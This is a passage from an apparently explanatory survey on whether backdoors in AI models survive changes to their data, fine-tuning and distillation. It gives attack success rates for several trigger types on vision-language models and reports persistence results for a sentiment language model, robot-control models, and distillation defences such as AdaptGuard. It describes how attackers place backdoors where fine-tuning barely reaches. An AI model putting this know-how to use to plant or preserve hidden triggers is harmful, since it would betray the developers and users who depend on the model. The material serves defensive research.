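The researchers created the shifts by using an image generator to redraw the attacker's pictures in an expressionist or realist style, and a language model to lengthen or shorten the questions and answers. They poisoned 5% of the examples and tested the resulting model on ordinary photographs.

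Changed images did the most damage. Liang and colleagues report these ASRs on COCO photographs:

| Attack | Trigger | Trained on expressionist images | Trained on realist images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch of noise | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Blended | Faint noise over the whole image | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| LowFrequency | Change to the image's coarse structure | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.8% | 0.9% |
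| InputAware | Pattern generated for each image | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| DualKey | Optimised patch plus words in the question | 97.4% | 39.9% |

BadNets failed when the model was trained only on restyled images, apparently because the model learned the patch together with the style around it. A weak patch was not the cause, since BadNets kept a high attack success rate (ASR) even when 90% of the images were restyled and the other 10% were originals.

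Changing the questions mainly affected one attack, whose trigger rewrites the question in Shakespearean style. On Flickr30K, another set of photographs, this trigger had an ASR of 13% with longer questions and 24% with shorter ones, according to the study's supplement. Triggers made of unusual words, added sentences or special symbols stayed between 97% and 100%. The style trigger was already weaker than the others without any shift.

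Changing the answers did little to weaken most attacks. On Flickr30K, most kept an attack success rate (ASR) above 92%. The exceptions were the Shakespearean trigger, at 5% or less, and InputAware, at 79% with longer answers and 26% with shorter ones. The contrast between changing answers and changing images was clearest for WaNet, whose ASR was at least 96% when the answers changed but at most 0.5% when the images changed.

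The comparison between kinds of shift is not entirely fair, because the changes differed in size. By the researchers' own measure, the images changed a great deal, the questions moderately and the answers least. But changes to the answers should matter less anyway, because the trigger is in the image or the question, and rewriting the answers doesn't alter the pattern the model must recognise.

Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers transfer best when they are distinctive and do not depend on a particular dataset or model. Their attack, which places semi-transparent yellow ovals on important parts of the image, transferred about twice as well as BadNets on average, but less well than Blended. However, Blended had weak results on real photographs in the 2023 tests of source-free adaptation.

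### Which shifts have backdoors survived?

The evidence indicates that backdoors in image classifiers can survive fine-tuning with labels in three situations. A backdoor can carry over to new classes if the victim keeps the relevant layers frozen, and to new sets of ordinary photographs if the fine-tuning is light. It can also survive an update of the whole network if the attacker anticipated the task and the new images differ only moderately, as between hospitals or between two collections of aerial pictures. None of these experiments shows a backdoor surviving when the whole network is updated on labelled data and the images change as much as from street photographs to handwriting.

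In the 2023 experiments without target labels, however, triggers much stronger than the faint pattern in Poison-then-Hide often still worked after a large change in appearance.

Research on other kinds of model suggests that the victim's training data matter as much as the size of the shift. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor in a language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. After full fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, the ASR was 67% and accuracy on reviews was 81%. When the victim mixed some of the original reviews into the new training data, accuracy rose to 88%, but the ASR also returned to 100%.

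An attacker can also put the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) applies this idea to models that control robots. After clean fine-tuning, its average attack success rate was 95.3% on a simulated benchmark and 79.8% on real robot tasks, compared with 31.7% and 36.6% for an earlier attack.

Replacing all the weights removes that option, but a backdoor may still carry over to the new model. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), backdoors with artificial triggers almost never passed from a teacher to a student trained on clean data, as in the earlier distillation experiments. A backdoor tied to features of ordinary images did pass, because the clean images kept activating those features. AdaptGuard's distillation may therefore fail against such a backdoor.
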